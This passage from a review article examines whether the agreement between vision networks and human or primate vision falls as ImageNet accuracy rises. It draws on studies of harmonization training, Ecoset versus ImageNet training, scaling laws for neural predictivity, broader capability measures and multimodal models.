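### Training networks to use human cues

Fel and colleagues tested more directly whether high accuracy requires nonhuman cues. They developed the neural harmonizer, a training method that rewards a network for giving the right label and for relying on the same parts of the picture as people. The human data came from ClickMe, a game whose players tended to mark animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

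In training, a network adjusts its connections to reduce a number called the loss. For a picture *x*, the harmonizer's loss is

*L* = λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*z*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*(*x*)))<sup>+</sup> − *z*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>(φ))<sup>+</sup>‖<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>label</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> θ<sub>*j*</sub>².

Here *g*(*x*) is the network's importance map and φ is the human map. *P*<sub>*i*</sub> blurs and shrinks a map to level *i*, so the comparison covers fine details and larger regions. The function *z* puts the two maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only areas of above-average importance. The first term is large when the network and people rely on different parts of the picture.

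The second term, *L*<sub>label</sub>, is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The third penalizes large connection strengths θ<sub>*j*</sub>, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> weight the first and third terms. The networks trained on all of ImageNet's training pictures, but pictures without a human map contributed nothing to the first term.

Fel and colleagues report ClickMe results for four networks, and both accuracy and alignment with people improved in all four. They give exact figures only for the vision transformer.

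| Network | Alignment on ClickMe | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT) | From 28.7% to 72.6% | 4% better |
| VGG16 | Improved, no figure given | Improved, no figure given |
| ResNet-50 | Improved, no figure given | Improved, no figure given |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Large improvement, no figure given | Minimal improvement, no figure given |

Some improvement in alignment is unsurprising, because the networks were trained and tested on the same kind of map. But the test used different pictures, and the transformer would have scored less than 38% if it had only favoured the centre, as the average human map does.

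Harmonized networks also became more humanlike in the animal test, which was not used to train them. But the transformer's attention maps matched people about as well before harmonization (a correlation of 0.39) as after it (0.38). Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonization changes how the network uses visual information to decide more than it changes where the network attends.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because they could come from the extra information human maps give about where the object is or from the training recipe. ResNet-50 and VGG16 matched their published accuracies when trained with the same recipe but without the harmonizer. The researchers do not describe such a check for the transformer, so part of its 4% gain may come from the recipe. The basic result holds either way, since matching people more closely did not make any of the four networks less accurate.

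In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks, including a ConvNeXt and a transformer hybrid called MaxViT, without using any neural data. On average, these networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did, in both monkeys and both brain areas tested.

This is evidence that the training method matters more than the network's design, but the choice of neurons may have favoured the harmonized networks. The recordings came from regions that respond strongly to faces, and networks trained on the human maps learn to focus on animals' faces. Recordings from neurons that don't respond more to faces than to other objects would give a fairer test.

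Accuracy and humanlikeness can rise together, so networks of the kinds tested do not need nonhuman cues to score well on ImageNet. It is unknown whether this holds for the very largest networks, because Fel and colleagues did not harmonize any of them. They suggest that models such as CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of pictures paired with text, might need more human maps than ClickMe provides.

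These results also do not show that nonhuman cues caused the decline in ordinary networks. The harmonizer might make any network more humanlike, whatever had made it less so. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that recent networks differ from people because they have become better than people at ImageNet or because they exploit shortcuts in it.

Ordinary training could favour nonhuman cues even though high accuracy does not require them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that networks come to depend on textures and other simple cues when these predict the labels reliably early in training. Its experiments used artificial shapes, digits and small photographs, so the effect may differ on ImageNet. But ordinary ImageNet training does not penalise a network for using an angler's fingers to recognise a fish,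 as long as the label is right.

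## Does the decline appear when models are trained and scored on other datasets?

Networks trained and scored on Ecoset, a dataset of everyday categories, do not show the decline, but neither do the ImageNet networks in the same study. With both datasets, neural predictivity keeps rising as accuracy rises, but more slowly among the accurate networks. The slowdown is therefore probably not peculiar to ImageNet. The study provides less evidence about whether ImageNet causes the decline, because it did not reproduce the decline.

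### How Ecoset differs from ImageNet

*An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced Ecoset because ImageNet seemed a strange basis for modelling human vision. ImageNet has many dog breeds but no class for people, even though the human brain has several regions that respond strongly to faces and bodies.

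They scored English nouns by how often each occurs in American film and television subtitles and how concrete people judge it to be. ("Strawberry" is much more concrete than "hope".) They then went through the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns by hand. They kept only basic-level categories, such as "dog", and dropped parts of objects, such as wheels and hands, and categories with fewer than 700 available pictures. This left 565 categories, including "man", "woman" and "child", with about 1.5 million pictures.

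Ecoset differs from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet much more in its categories than in the source of its pictures. About 94% of its pictures come from the full ImageNet database, which includes the 1,000-class version, though only 12.7% of them appear in that version. If networks learn something unhumanlike from the way people photograph objects for the web, they could learn it from either dataset.

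Ecoset is a better test of the explanations that attribute the decline to ImageNet's labels. Its categories are broad, and its creators expect fewer than 4% of the pictures in each to be mislabelled. For pictures from the ImageNet database, they inspected 100 random examples per category and cleaned the whole category by hand if more than four were mislabelled.

### The same networks trained on both datasets

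Mehrer and colleagues trained two network designs ten times on each dataset, each time from a different random starting point. One was a version of AlexNet. The other, vNet, was a new ten-layer network. Its units respond to a larger part of the picture in each successive layer, and the size increases at about the same rate as along the human visual system.

They then measured how similar each network's responses to different pictures were, and compared these similarities with those in scans of people's higher visual areas, without fitting a mapping between network and brain. One set of scans came from five people who had seen 1,200 photographs, and the other from 15 people who had seen 92 objects on a grey background.

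In the late layers, the networks trained on Ecoset matched the scans better than those trained on ImageNet, with both designs and both sets of scans. The gain was up to 17 percentage points of the explainable variation. It was about six points for people's judgments of how alike the 92 objects were. Mehrer and colleagues call these gains modest, and the ImageNet-trained AlexNet did better in some earlier layers.

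Ecoset's advantage remained when the researchers cut both datasets to 565 categories with matching numbers of pictures and retrained vNet, so it did not come from the number of categories or pictures. It was largest for people and animals, although animate things make up only 19% of Ecoset, compared with 39% of ImageNet. That fits the idea that a network gains more from learning "dog" than from learning many breeds, but Ecoset also contains different kinds of things, so the experiment can't separate the effect of broader categories from the effect of different content.

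AlexNet reached 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.8% on Ecoset, and vNet reached 59.3% and 65.3%. The two designs are too close in accuracy to show whether humanlikeness falls as accuracy rises.

### Other comparisons between training sets

In most of the tests in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), models trained on Ecoset matched human similarity judgments less well than the same models trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues had earlier found the same with three other sets of judgments. It is unclear why these results differ from the 2021 results, which were based on a different set of judgments.

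*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested whether training AlexNet on Ecoset would give it a humanlike bias towards treating objects shaped like animals as animals. The patterns of similarity among the pictures were strikingly alike in the Ecoset and ImageNet versions.

The choice of dataset matters more when one dataset is very narrow. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared how well ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, scenes or faces predicted scanned responses in human brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. The networks trained on ImageNet or scenes did better than the one trained only on faces.

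Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a possible explanation for why two broad datasets give such similar results. They broke down the activity of many networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and checked which of these recurred in networks with other designs, tasks and training data. The recurring dimensions matched human brain scans best, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed how similar it was to the brain. If this explanation is right, whatever a network learns only from ImageNet should do little to raise or lower this kind of score.

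ImageNet's photographs do not prevent a close match with people either. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on these photographs with a few broad labels, and those networks matched human similarity judgments more closely than any other model they tested. The other models included CLIP and DINOv3, which learns without labels, and both were trained on far larger collections.

### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

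Finding the shape of the trend requires many networks that differ in accuracy but are otherwise trained similarly. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600, mostly on ImageNet and Ecoset, for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025). The networks came from six families, including ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers, and their training data ranged from one image per category to the whole dataset.

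The tests came from Brain-Score. Four measured how well a network predicted recordings from successive areas of the monkey visual system (V1, V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex). A fifth measured whether the network confused the same objects as primates did. Linsley and colleagues used the same inferotemporal recordings to report the reversal near 70% accuracy.

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the results with scaling curves, which relate a score to the resources spent on training. Written in terms of the score *S*, the basic formula is

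*S* = *S*<sub>max</sub> − *A* *X*<sup>−α</sup>.

*X* is the amount of a resource, such as training pictures, connections in the network or computation. *S*<sub>max</sub> is the limit that the score approaches as *X* grows. *A* sets how far below that limit the curve starts, and α sets how quickly the gap closes.

For the brain recordings, they estimated

*S* = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>,

where *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations. Each tenfold increase in computation thus closes about 31% of the remaining gap. Going from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations raises the predicted score from 0.39 to 0.42, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 0.44.

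Agreement with primate confusions followed a different curve, *S* = 1 − 1.4 *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>. A tenfold increase in computation closes only 13% of the remaining gap, but the curve's limit is a perfect score. So this measure kept improving with more computation, while the match to neurons levelled off.

They also fitted curves to the average score on all five tests. The estimated limit as the number of training pictures grows is 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for Ecoset. The limit as the number of connections grows is 0.44. These limits are extrapolations and probably describe only the range of networks tested. If the behavioural score kept rising towards 1 while the brain scores settled at 0.48, the average would end up near 0.58.

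A bigger problem is that, as long as *A* and α are positive, the formula can only rise towards its limit. The fitted curve would show a plateau even if the best networks got worse.

Gokce and Schrimpf also plotted the scores against accuracy, which is a more useful check. Agreement with primate confusions rose closely with accuracy on both ImageNet and Ecoset. The match to neurons rose and then levelled off, and they do not report a fall. Schrimpf and colleagues also found a levelling-off in 2018, but the newer study controlled the networks' training far better.

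### Scenes, digits and training without labels

Gokce and Schrimpf also trained ResNet-18 networks on several other datasets, including a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k with about 11 million pictures in 10,450 classes. The results for this dataset fell close to the curves for ImageNet and Ecoset, even though it has ten times as many classes as standard ImageNet.

Networks trained on Places365, which contains 1.8 million pictures of scenes such as landscapes and rooms, scored below the curves. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits barely improved the match. A large number of pictures is therefore not enough, and they also need to show a wide range of objects. ImageNet seems to be about as good as Ecoset in this respect.

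The levelling-off also seems to depend little on labels. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNets on ImageNet with SimCLR, which uses no labels. It makes altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping, and trains the network to recognise which copies came from the same original. The match to neurons levelled off again, while agreement with primate confusions kept rising. Because these networks were trained without labels, dog-breed labels and labelling errors can't explain their plateau, but the photographs still could.

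### Accuracy and eight sets of brain data

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested the same collection of networks on much more brain data, using three sets of recordings from monkeys and five sets of human data. The human data included brain scans and measurements of the brain's electrical and magnetic signals taken from outside the head (EEG and MEG).

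They measured each network's neural predictivity for each brain area or group of sensors, and compared it with the network's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on. The Ecoset networks' training labels and accuracy scores therefore did not come from ImageNet, which makes this close to an adequate test of whether ImageNet explains the decline.

Accuracy and neural predictivity were positively correlated for all 84 areas or sensor groups with both training datasets, and all 168 correlations were statistically significant. The table shows the correlations for the networks trained on ImageNet.

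| Brain data | Pictures | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey neurons in V1 and V2 | 135 textures | 0.38 in V1, 0.53 in V2 |
| Monkey neurons in V4 and inferotemporal cortex (Brain-Score) | 3,200 objects on natural backgrounds | 0.70 in V4, 0.83 in inferotemporal cortex |
| Monkey neurons in V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex | 22,248 photographs from THINGS | 0.62 in V1, 0.78 in V4, 0.82 in inferotemporal cortex |
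| Scans of eight people | 70,000 natural scenes | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Scans of three people | 8,640 photographs from THINGS | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| EEG (two datasets) and MEG | 16,740 to 22,248 photographs from THINGS | 0.65 to 0.86 |

In the monkey recordings, the correlations were strongest in the later visual areas, and the Ecoset networks showed the same order. Linsley and colleagues report the decline in inferotemporal cortex, so a correlation of 0.83 there is striking, even though it was calculated across the full range of accuracy.

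The 168 correlations are not independent, because all of them come from the same collection of networks, five of the eight datasets use pictures from THINGS, and some of the brain areas overlap or contain one another. Still, the recordings come from different species, laboratories and kinds of equipment, so a flaw in one experiment could not have produced the whole pattern.

Much of the correlation comes from the least accurate networks, many of which had trained on only a few pictures per category. Gokce and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on networks with at least 40% accuracy, using the average score across the eight datasets. The correlation was 0.72 for the 124 Ecoset networks and 0.67 for the 142 ImageNet networks. Neural predictivity still rose with accuracy in this range, but less steeply than over the full range.

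Ecoset is easier than ImageNet, so the 40% cutoff does not select equally capable networks from the two datasets. Both designs that Mehrer and colleagues trained scored about six points higher on Ecoset. The results are similar despite this mismatch, which makes them more convincing because they don't depend on matching the two accuracy scales exactly.

### Could these correlations hide a decline?

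A positive correlation among networks above 40% accuracy does not rule out a decline among the most accurate ones. If the networks were spread evenly between 40% and 80% accuracy, and neural predictivity rose steadily up to 70% and then fell at the same rate, the correlation would still be 0.90. Gokce and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for networks above 70%, where the decline is supposed to begin.

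Their other figures are somewhat reassuring. The most accurate network for which they give an exact accuracy is ViT-S, a small vision transformer, at 78.3%. Its average neural predictivity is 0.529. The much larger ViT-L, which is presumably more accurate, scores 0.539, a tiny increase rather than a decline. They describe the most accurate networks in general as having similar scores.

The study therefore covers at least about the first eight points of the range in which Linsley and colleagues found a decline in the Brain-Score recordings. It provides much less evidence about accuracies near 90%. Its brain data also do not include the Harvard recordings used to compare EVA-02 and MobileNetV3.

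The Ecoset results count against the ImageNet explanation. If ImageNet's dog breeds, wrong labels or usual backgrounds had stopped accurate networks from becoming more brainlike, the Ecoset networks should have kept improving after the ImageNet ones slowed down. But they slowed down in much the same way. Gokce and colleagues conclude that the link between accuracy and neural predictivity comes from object recognition in general, not from ImageNet's labels.

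That conclusion is reasonable for the slowing rise, but it doesn't directly apply to the decline, because these networks showed no decline with ImageNet that changing the training set could remove. To blame ImageNet for the decline, researchers would need a set of networks that shows it with ImageNet but not with another dataset, and these results include no such set.

The slowdown might also come partly from the brain data. Fitting the linear mapping takes many pairs of pictures and brain responses, and Gokce and colleagues found that adding more pairs raised the scores more than changing the networks did. For four of the eight datasets, their curves predict that the scores would keep rising towards a perfect match with more pairs. Good networks may look more alike than they are because the mapping has too few examples to reveal their differences.

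The choice of measure seems to matter less. Gokce and colleagues repeated their analysis of training resources with two measures that compare similarities between pictures and need no fitted mapping. The trends were in the same direction but weaker.

But the rise might not extend to very unusual pictures. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested how well 38 networks predicted the responses of V4 neurons in three monkeys. They fitted the mappings from networks to neurons on pictures of objects against natural backgrounds, then tested them on computer-generated patterns that resembled no object. With ResNet-50, the mapping predicted 85% of the neurons well on ordinary pictures but only 38% on the patterns.

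Ren and Bashivan also measured the networks' accuracy on several common object-recognition tests, including drawings, distorted photographs and objects in unfamiliar settings. None of these accuracies closely tracked how well a network predicted responses to the patterns, so the results show neither a rise nor a decline. This suggests that the steady correlations in the larger study may depend on its animal and human subjects having seen fairly ordinary pictures, although even textures gave positive correlations in V1 and V2.

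### Networks trained on much larger collections

The most accurate classifiers usually learn from more data than either ImageNet or Ecoset provides. Gokce and colleagues therefore added 12 pretrained ConvNeXts and vision transformers from the TIMM library, most of which had trained on between 14 million and 2.2 billion images. These networks included versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The researchers fitted the scaling curves without them, then checked whether the curves predicted the networks' scores.

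CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 had about the same neural predictivity as one another and as the best of the other networks, despite large differences in size and training data, and none fell clearly below the plateau. But the study compared predictivity with training resources, not accuracy, so it does not show where these networks would lie on a plot like Linsley and colleagues'. The 12 networks also do not appear to include any from the EVA family, which had the highest accuracies on that plot.

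Gokce and Schrimpf ran a broader check in 2025 on 94 ready-made networks, again including CLIP and DINOv2. They tested some before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Networks with more pretraining agreed better with primate behaviour, but their match to monkey neurons levelled off, as it did for the networks trained only on ImageNet or Ecoset.

Gokce and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, which learned from video; a small version of Qwen3-VL, which handles both pictures and text; and a ResNet-152 trained to resist misleading pictures. These quite different models had similar average scores, but Qwen3-VL did best on the human scans and MEG, while the ResNet did best on the monkey recordings and EEG. An average across brain datasets can therefore obscure differences between models.

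Training on brain data can raise networks above the plateau, so it is not a fixed limit. Gokce and colleagues trained several networks further on a mixture of ImageNet and brain responses. For ViT-S, neural predictivity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Predictivity also rose and accuracy also fell for ViT-L, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50. The scores dropped when the researchers shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures, which shows that the gains depended on real information about the brain.

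Here, networks became more brainlike as they became less accurate. But the changes are very small, and accuracy may have fallen only because finished classifiers were trained on a second task. The networks that Fel and colleagues harmonized became both more brainlike and more accurate.

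## Does the decline appear when capability is measured more broadly than by ImageNet?

Few studies have tested whether the decline appears under broader measures of capability. Most studies that use such measures don't measure humanlikeness, and most studies of humanlikeness use ImageNet accuracy to measure capability. In the few that come close to combining the two, more capable models look more humanlike, less humanlike, or split into a very humanlike group and a very unhumanlike one, depending on the tests. The decline could therefore be specific to ImageNet accuracy, but there is too little evidence to show that it is.

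As with corrected labels, a new capability measure can remove the decline only if it ranks the models differently from ImageNet.

### How well ImageNet accuracy predicts other abilities

In some conditions, ranking models by their average accuracy across a broader set of datasets would hardly change their order. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, textures and scenes. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 when they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its final features, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network. It dropped to 0.55 when they trained the same designs from scratch on the new datasets.

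Kornblith and colleagues found the 0.99 correlation only when they trained all 16 networks with the same settings. With ready-made networks and unchanged features, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. The difference came mainly from settings such as label smoothing and dropout, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

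This matters for the decline because Linsley and colleagues used ready-made networks, and most tests of humanlikeness also use a network's features as they are. Label smoothing lowered the Perceptual Scores of deeper ResNets too, again with barely any change in ImageNet accuracy. Some training settings may therefore make a network's features both less useful and less humanlike while barely changing its ImageNet accuracy. Such networks would score lower on a broader measure of capability, which could weaken the decline.

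All 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead used six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical uses. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset, adjusting the training settings for every network. The table shows the results for networks with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy, which is roughly where the decline begins in the Brain-Score recordings. The slope is the number of points gained on the new task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

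| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading eye disease from pictures of the retina | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Classifying proteins in microscope pictures | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.00 |

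On at least one of the tasks with flat results, the networks still had room to improve. For eye disease, Fang and colleagues used more varied training pictures, higher resolution and extra data to raise a ResNet-50's agreement with clinicians to 0.896, while the winner of a public competition had reached 0.936. With the same changes, ResNet-152, which is larger and more accurate on ImageNet, reached only 0.890.

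Most of these tasks are poor measures of everyday vision because few people can do things like grade retinal images. The animal photographs are closest to what people usually see, and higher ImageNet accuracy helped a little with those.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether a very different benchmark would have favoured the same network designs. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. None of the classes are in ImageNet, and they are largely unrelated to one another. A program chose the pictures by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The labels are so noisy that the best network reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

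Salaudeen and Hardt trained six designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot and tested them there. The designs ranked in the same order as when trained and tested on ImageNet, and the other five improved on AlexNet by a similar proportion on both datasets. Progress on ImageNet therefore did not depend on its particular classes or on careful labelling. But these designs span about a decade and differ greatly in accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about how the most accurate networks, only a few points apart, would rank. Salaudeen and Hardt did not measure humanlikeness.

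ImageNet accuracy is a good proxy for capability when researchers compare similarly trained networks on web photographs of objects, but a poor one when they use pretrained networks' features without further training, and for many scientific or medical images.

### Learning from a few examples

The largest study to combine humanlikeness with a capability measure other than ImageNet accuracy is Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, which covers 491 networks from the TIMM library. The researchers measured capability by training simple classifiers on each network's features to recognise 100 new classes of object, with one to 80 examples per class. They measured humanlikeness by comparing how similar pictures were in each network's representation with more than 425,000 human judgments.

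The relationship between humanlikeness and learning new classes was U-shaped. The five most humanlike networks learned the new classes best, however many examples they had. Networks with average humanlikeness did worst, and the least humanlike ones fell in between. The U-shape remained after a statistical correction for ImageNet accuracy.

Plotted against few-shot learning, this pattern would look like a fork, with the most capable networks including both very humanlike and very unhumanlike ones. A line through the average network could slope up or down, but a line through the most humanlike networks at each level of few-shot learning, which is how Linsley and colleagues drew theirs, would probably keep rising.

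Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U-shape from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a learner by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries

*C* = 1 + ε log<sub>2</sub> ε + (1 − ε) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε)

bits of information. *C* is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they disagree half the time. It returns to 1 if they always disagree, because the learner can then reverse every answer.

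The theory explains why humanlike networks learn quickly from human labels. It is less convincing for the least humanlike networks, because their features are probably unusual rather than the exact opposite of human ones. The BEiT networks, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, were all very unlike people and good at few-shot learning. Their training may produce features that are useful but not humanlike.

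Few-shot learning is also only slightly broader than ImageNet accuracy as a measure, because the new classes were mostly everyday things in small web photographs. The U-shape was weaker when the networks had to learn types of clothing, and weaker still with handwritten digits.

### Segmentation, 3D tasks and mixed test suites

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured capability much more broadly, with a suite of varied visual tasks called VTAB. They tested 78 vision models and found that those that did better on VTAB were more similar to one another. To compare two models, they found each picture's nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared.

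However, this measures how similar models are to one another, not to people. Huh and colleagues cite other work to link models to brains. Capable models could be converging on human vision or on something else that works well.

In a side result, they found that versions of CLIP became less similar to language models after fine-tuning to classify ImageNet pictures. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so this weakly suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet discards some of the structure that people find meaningful.

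Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested whether the features that models share are also humanlike. For each of 162 models, they broke down the similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted both the responses of monkey neurons (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). But ImageNet accuracy had almost no correlation with how widely a model's dimensions were shared (−0.04 among 101 models).

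It would be easy to conclude that accuracy is also unrelated to humanlikeness, but that does not follow. If *x* and *y* have a correlation of *r*<sub>*xy*</sub>, and *y* and *z* have a correlation of *r*<sub>*yz*</sub>, then the correlation between *x* and *z* must lie within

*r*<sub>*xy*</sub>*r*<sub>*yz*</sub> ± √((1 − *r*<sub>*xy*</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>*yz*</sub>²)).

Even if both published correlations applied to the same models, the correlation between accuracy and the match to monkey neurons could be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.64. The match could therefore decline or rise steeply as accuracy increases. Mahner and colleagues do not report this correlation in their main results.

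The same formula is more informative for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which tested six vision transformers on ImageNet and on ADE20K, where a model must divide a scene into labelled regions. Its main subject is interpretability, meaning how well people can predict where a model's feature will respond in a new picture or describe what the feature represents. Interpretability, which is different from humanlikeness, had no statistically significant correlation with either capability measure.

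Colin and colleagues also measured how well the models matched human similarity judgments on THINGS, but they compared this only with interpretability. The plausibility of people's descriptions, a measure of interpretability, correlated at −0.77 with ADE20K scores and at 0.85 with the match to human judgments. Together, these imply that the correlation between ADE20K scores and the match to human judgments is between −0.99 and −0.32. Among these six models, those better at dividing up scenes therefore tended to be less humanlike on that test.

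This is something like a decline in humanlikeness when capability is measured by something other than ImageNet, but six models are far too few to establish a trend. The type of training could be the cause, because two of the models learned from labelled pictures and the other four were general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3.

Evidence from depth and other 3D tasks is even less direct. The study by Mahner and colleagues included 25 ResNet-50s from the Taskonomy project, each trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D tasks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), which compares many models with human brain scans, mentions in passing that the Taskonomy networks consistently matched the scans less well than all the others. These results show the effects of training on one narrow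 task, but not whether a general vision model becomes less humanlike as it gets better at judging depth.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that generalise better also predict human brain scans better. But it measures generalisation by ImageNet accuracy, so this is further evidence that brain prediction improves with ImageNet accuracy, not a test of a broader measure of capability.

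### Model size and length of training

Researchers can also vary model size and training length directly, since increasing either usually improves capability. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 and tested how well each predicted brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings from four.

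Four versions differed in size but trained for equally long on the same 1.7 billion pictures. The scores are so low because they are average correlations over many places in the brain, including some that respond only weakly to pictures.

| Connections in the network | Match to brain scans |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The match improved with size, but by less at each step, which looks more like approaching a plateau than declining. The comparison omits the largest version, which has seven billion connections. Raugel and colleagues give its final score elsewhere as 0.09, lower than all four scores in the comparison, but they may have calculated it differently, so it is unclear whether the improvement continues.

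Longer training also improved the match. The largest version reached half its final score after about 2% of its training. The match took longer to develop for higher-level brain areas than for early visual areas. By contrast, the Perceptual Scores of ResNets peaked early in training and then fell.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found the opposite effect of scale, with larger vision transformers and longer training reducing agreement with people's ratings of distorted pictures. The results may differ because these transformers learned to classify, whereas DINOv3 learned without labels, or because the tests of humanlikeness were very different.

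None of this research replaces a capability test. Raugel and colleagues do not report how well their versions performed on any visual task, so the results cannot show how humanlikeness changes as ability improves.

### Multimodal models

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude take both pictures and text, and their developers rarely judge them by ImageNet accuracy, so these models would be ideal for testing whether the decline extends beyond ImageNet. But many are available only through a company's service, which lets researchers compare the models' answers with people's but not examine their internal activity.

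The most relevant study, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models: 15 image networks, seven multimodal models that anyone can download and 23 available only as a service. Each model was asked to identify the objects in 80 black silhouettes by choosing from 16 categories. The researchers compared the models' errors with those of ten people who had seen the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment.

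More accurate models were slightly more humanlike overall, despite the title, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and error consistency. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four had errors at least as consistent with people's as different people's errors were with each other. All four were commercial multimodal models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 fell short of the human level, and half of them were below 78% of it.

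The seven downloadable models showed the opposite trend. Every model that was more accurate than people had lower error consistency than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was less accurate than people. With only seven models, differences in how developers trained them could easily explain this.

High accuracy limits error consistency when a model greatly outperforms people, although Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy does not restrict it. The ten people averaged 71.9% on the silhouettes, so a model with 95% accuracy could not score above 0.24, however humanlike its vision. The average between two people was 0.49, which no model above about 89% accuracy could reach. Some of the accurate models may have scored low for this reason alone, so the study could understate how humanlike they are.

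The commercial models also did well on odd-one-out judgments with THINGS pictures, where ten of the 23 beat the best image network. The downloadable models scored no higher than they would have by always choosing the same position. They had only 256 million to eight billion connections, so their poor results may reflect a limited ability to compare several pictures and answer in words.

The study still measures capability narrowly, by accuracy on the same silhouettes used for the humanlikeness score. Accuracy on 80 silhouettes is weak evidence of whether a model can read a chart, judge distances or find its way around a room. Athreya and Malladi do not compare humanlikeness with scores on a general test of visual ability.

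*GestaltBench* (2026) shows how uneven that ability can be. It tests whether models can combine scattered visual cues into a recognisable whole. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 28.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo and 18.3% for GPT-5.5. But on another of its comparisons, the best model scored 88.2%, above the human average of 71.4%.

These scores measure how many items the models and people got right, not whether they made the same mistakes, so they can't show a decline in humanlikeness. They do show that a model can be very capable in general and still lack an ability most people have. Whether such a model counts as "more capable" than an older image network depends on which visual tasks the measure includes.

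*Aligned Machine* (2026) comes closer to measuring humanlikeness. It compares human judgments of similarity with those of multimodal models that represent pictures and text in a common format. Agreement was only moderate and depended more on the task than on the model. But the study does not relate agreement to the models' general visual ability.

### The missing comparison

A proper test would measure one large pool of models on several kinds of capability and several kinds of humanlikeness. The pool should include many networks from the range where the decline appears. Researchers should test the pretrained ones before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, because otherwise they could mistake an effect of fine-tuning for an effect of capability.

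The capability tests could include ImageNet, animal photographs from automatic cameras, few-shot learning, ADE20K and depth estimation. Researchers should keep each network's features unchanged and train the same kind of small classifier or predictor on them for each task, so that the tests measure the same features that most humanlikeness tests use. They should report each ability separately, because an average could hide a decline that occurs with only some abilities.

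The match to brain scans would not be enough to measure humanlikeness. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that the best models predicted a person's scans at least as well as another person's scans did. It also found that very different models had similar scores, so this measure cannot reveal much of a trend. The comparison would also need monkey recordings, similarity judgments, importance maps and errors on pictures that are hard for both people and models.

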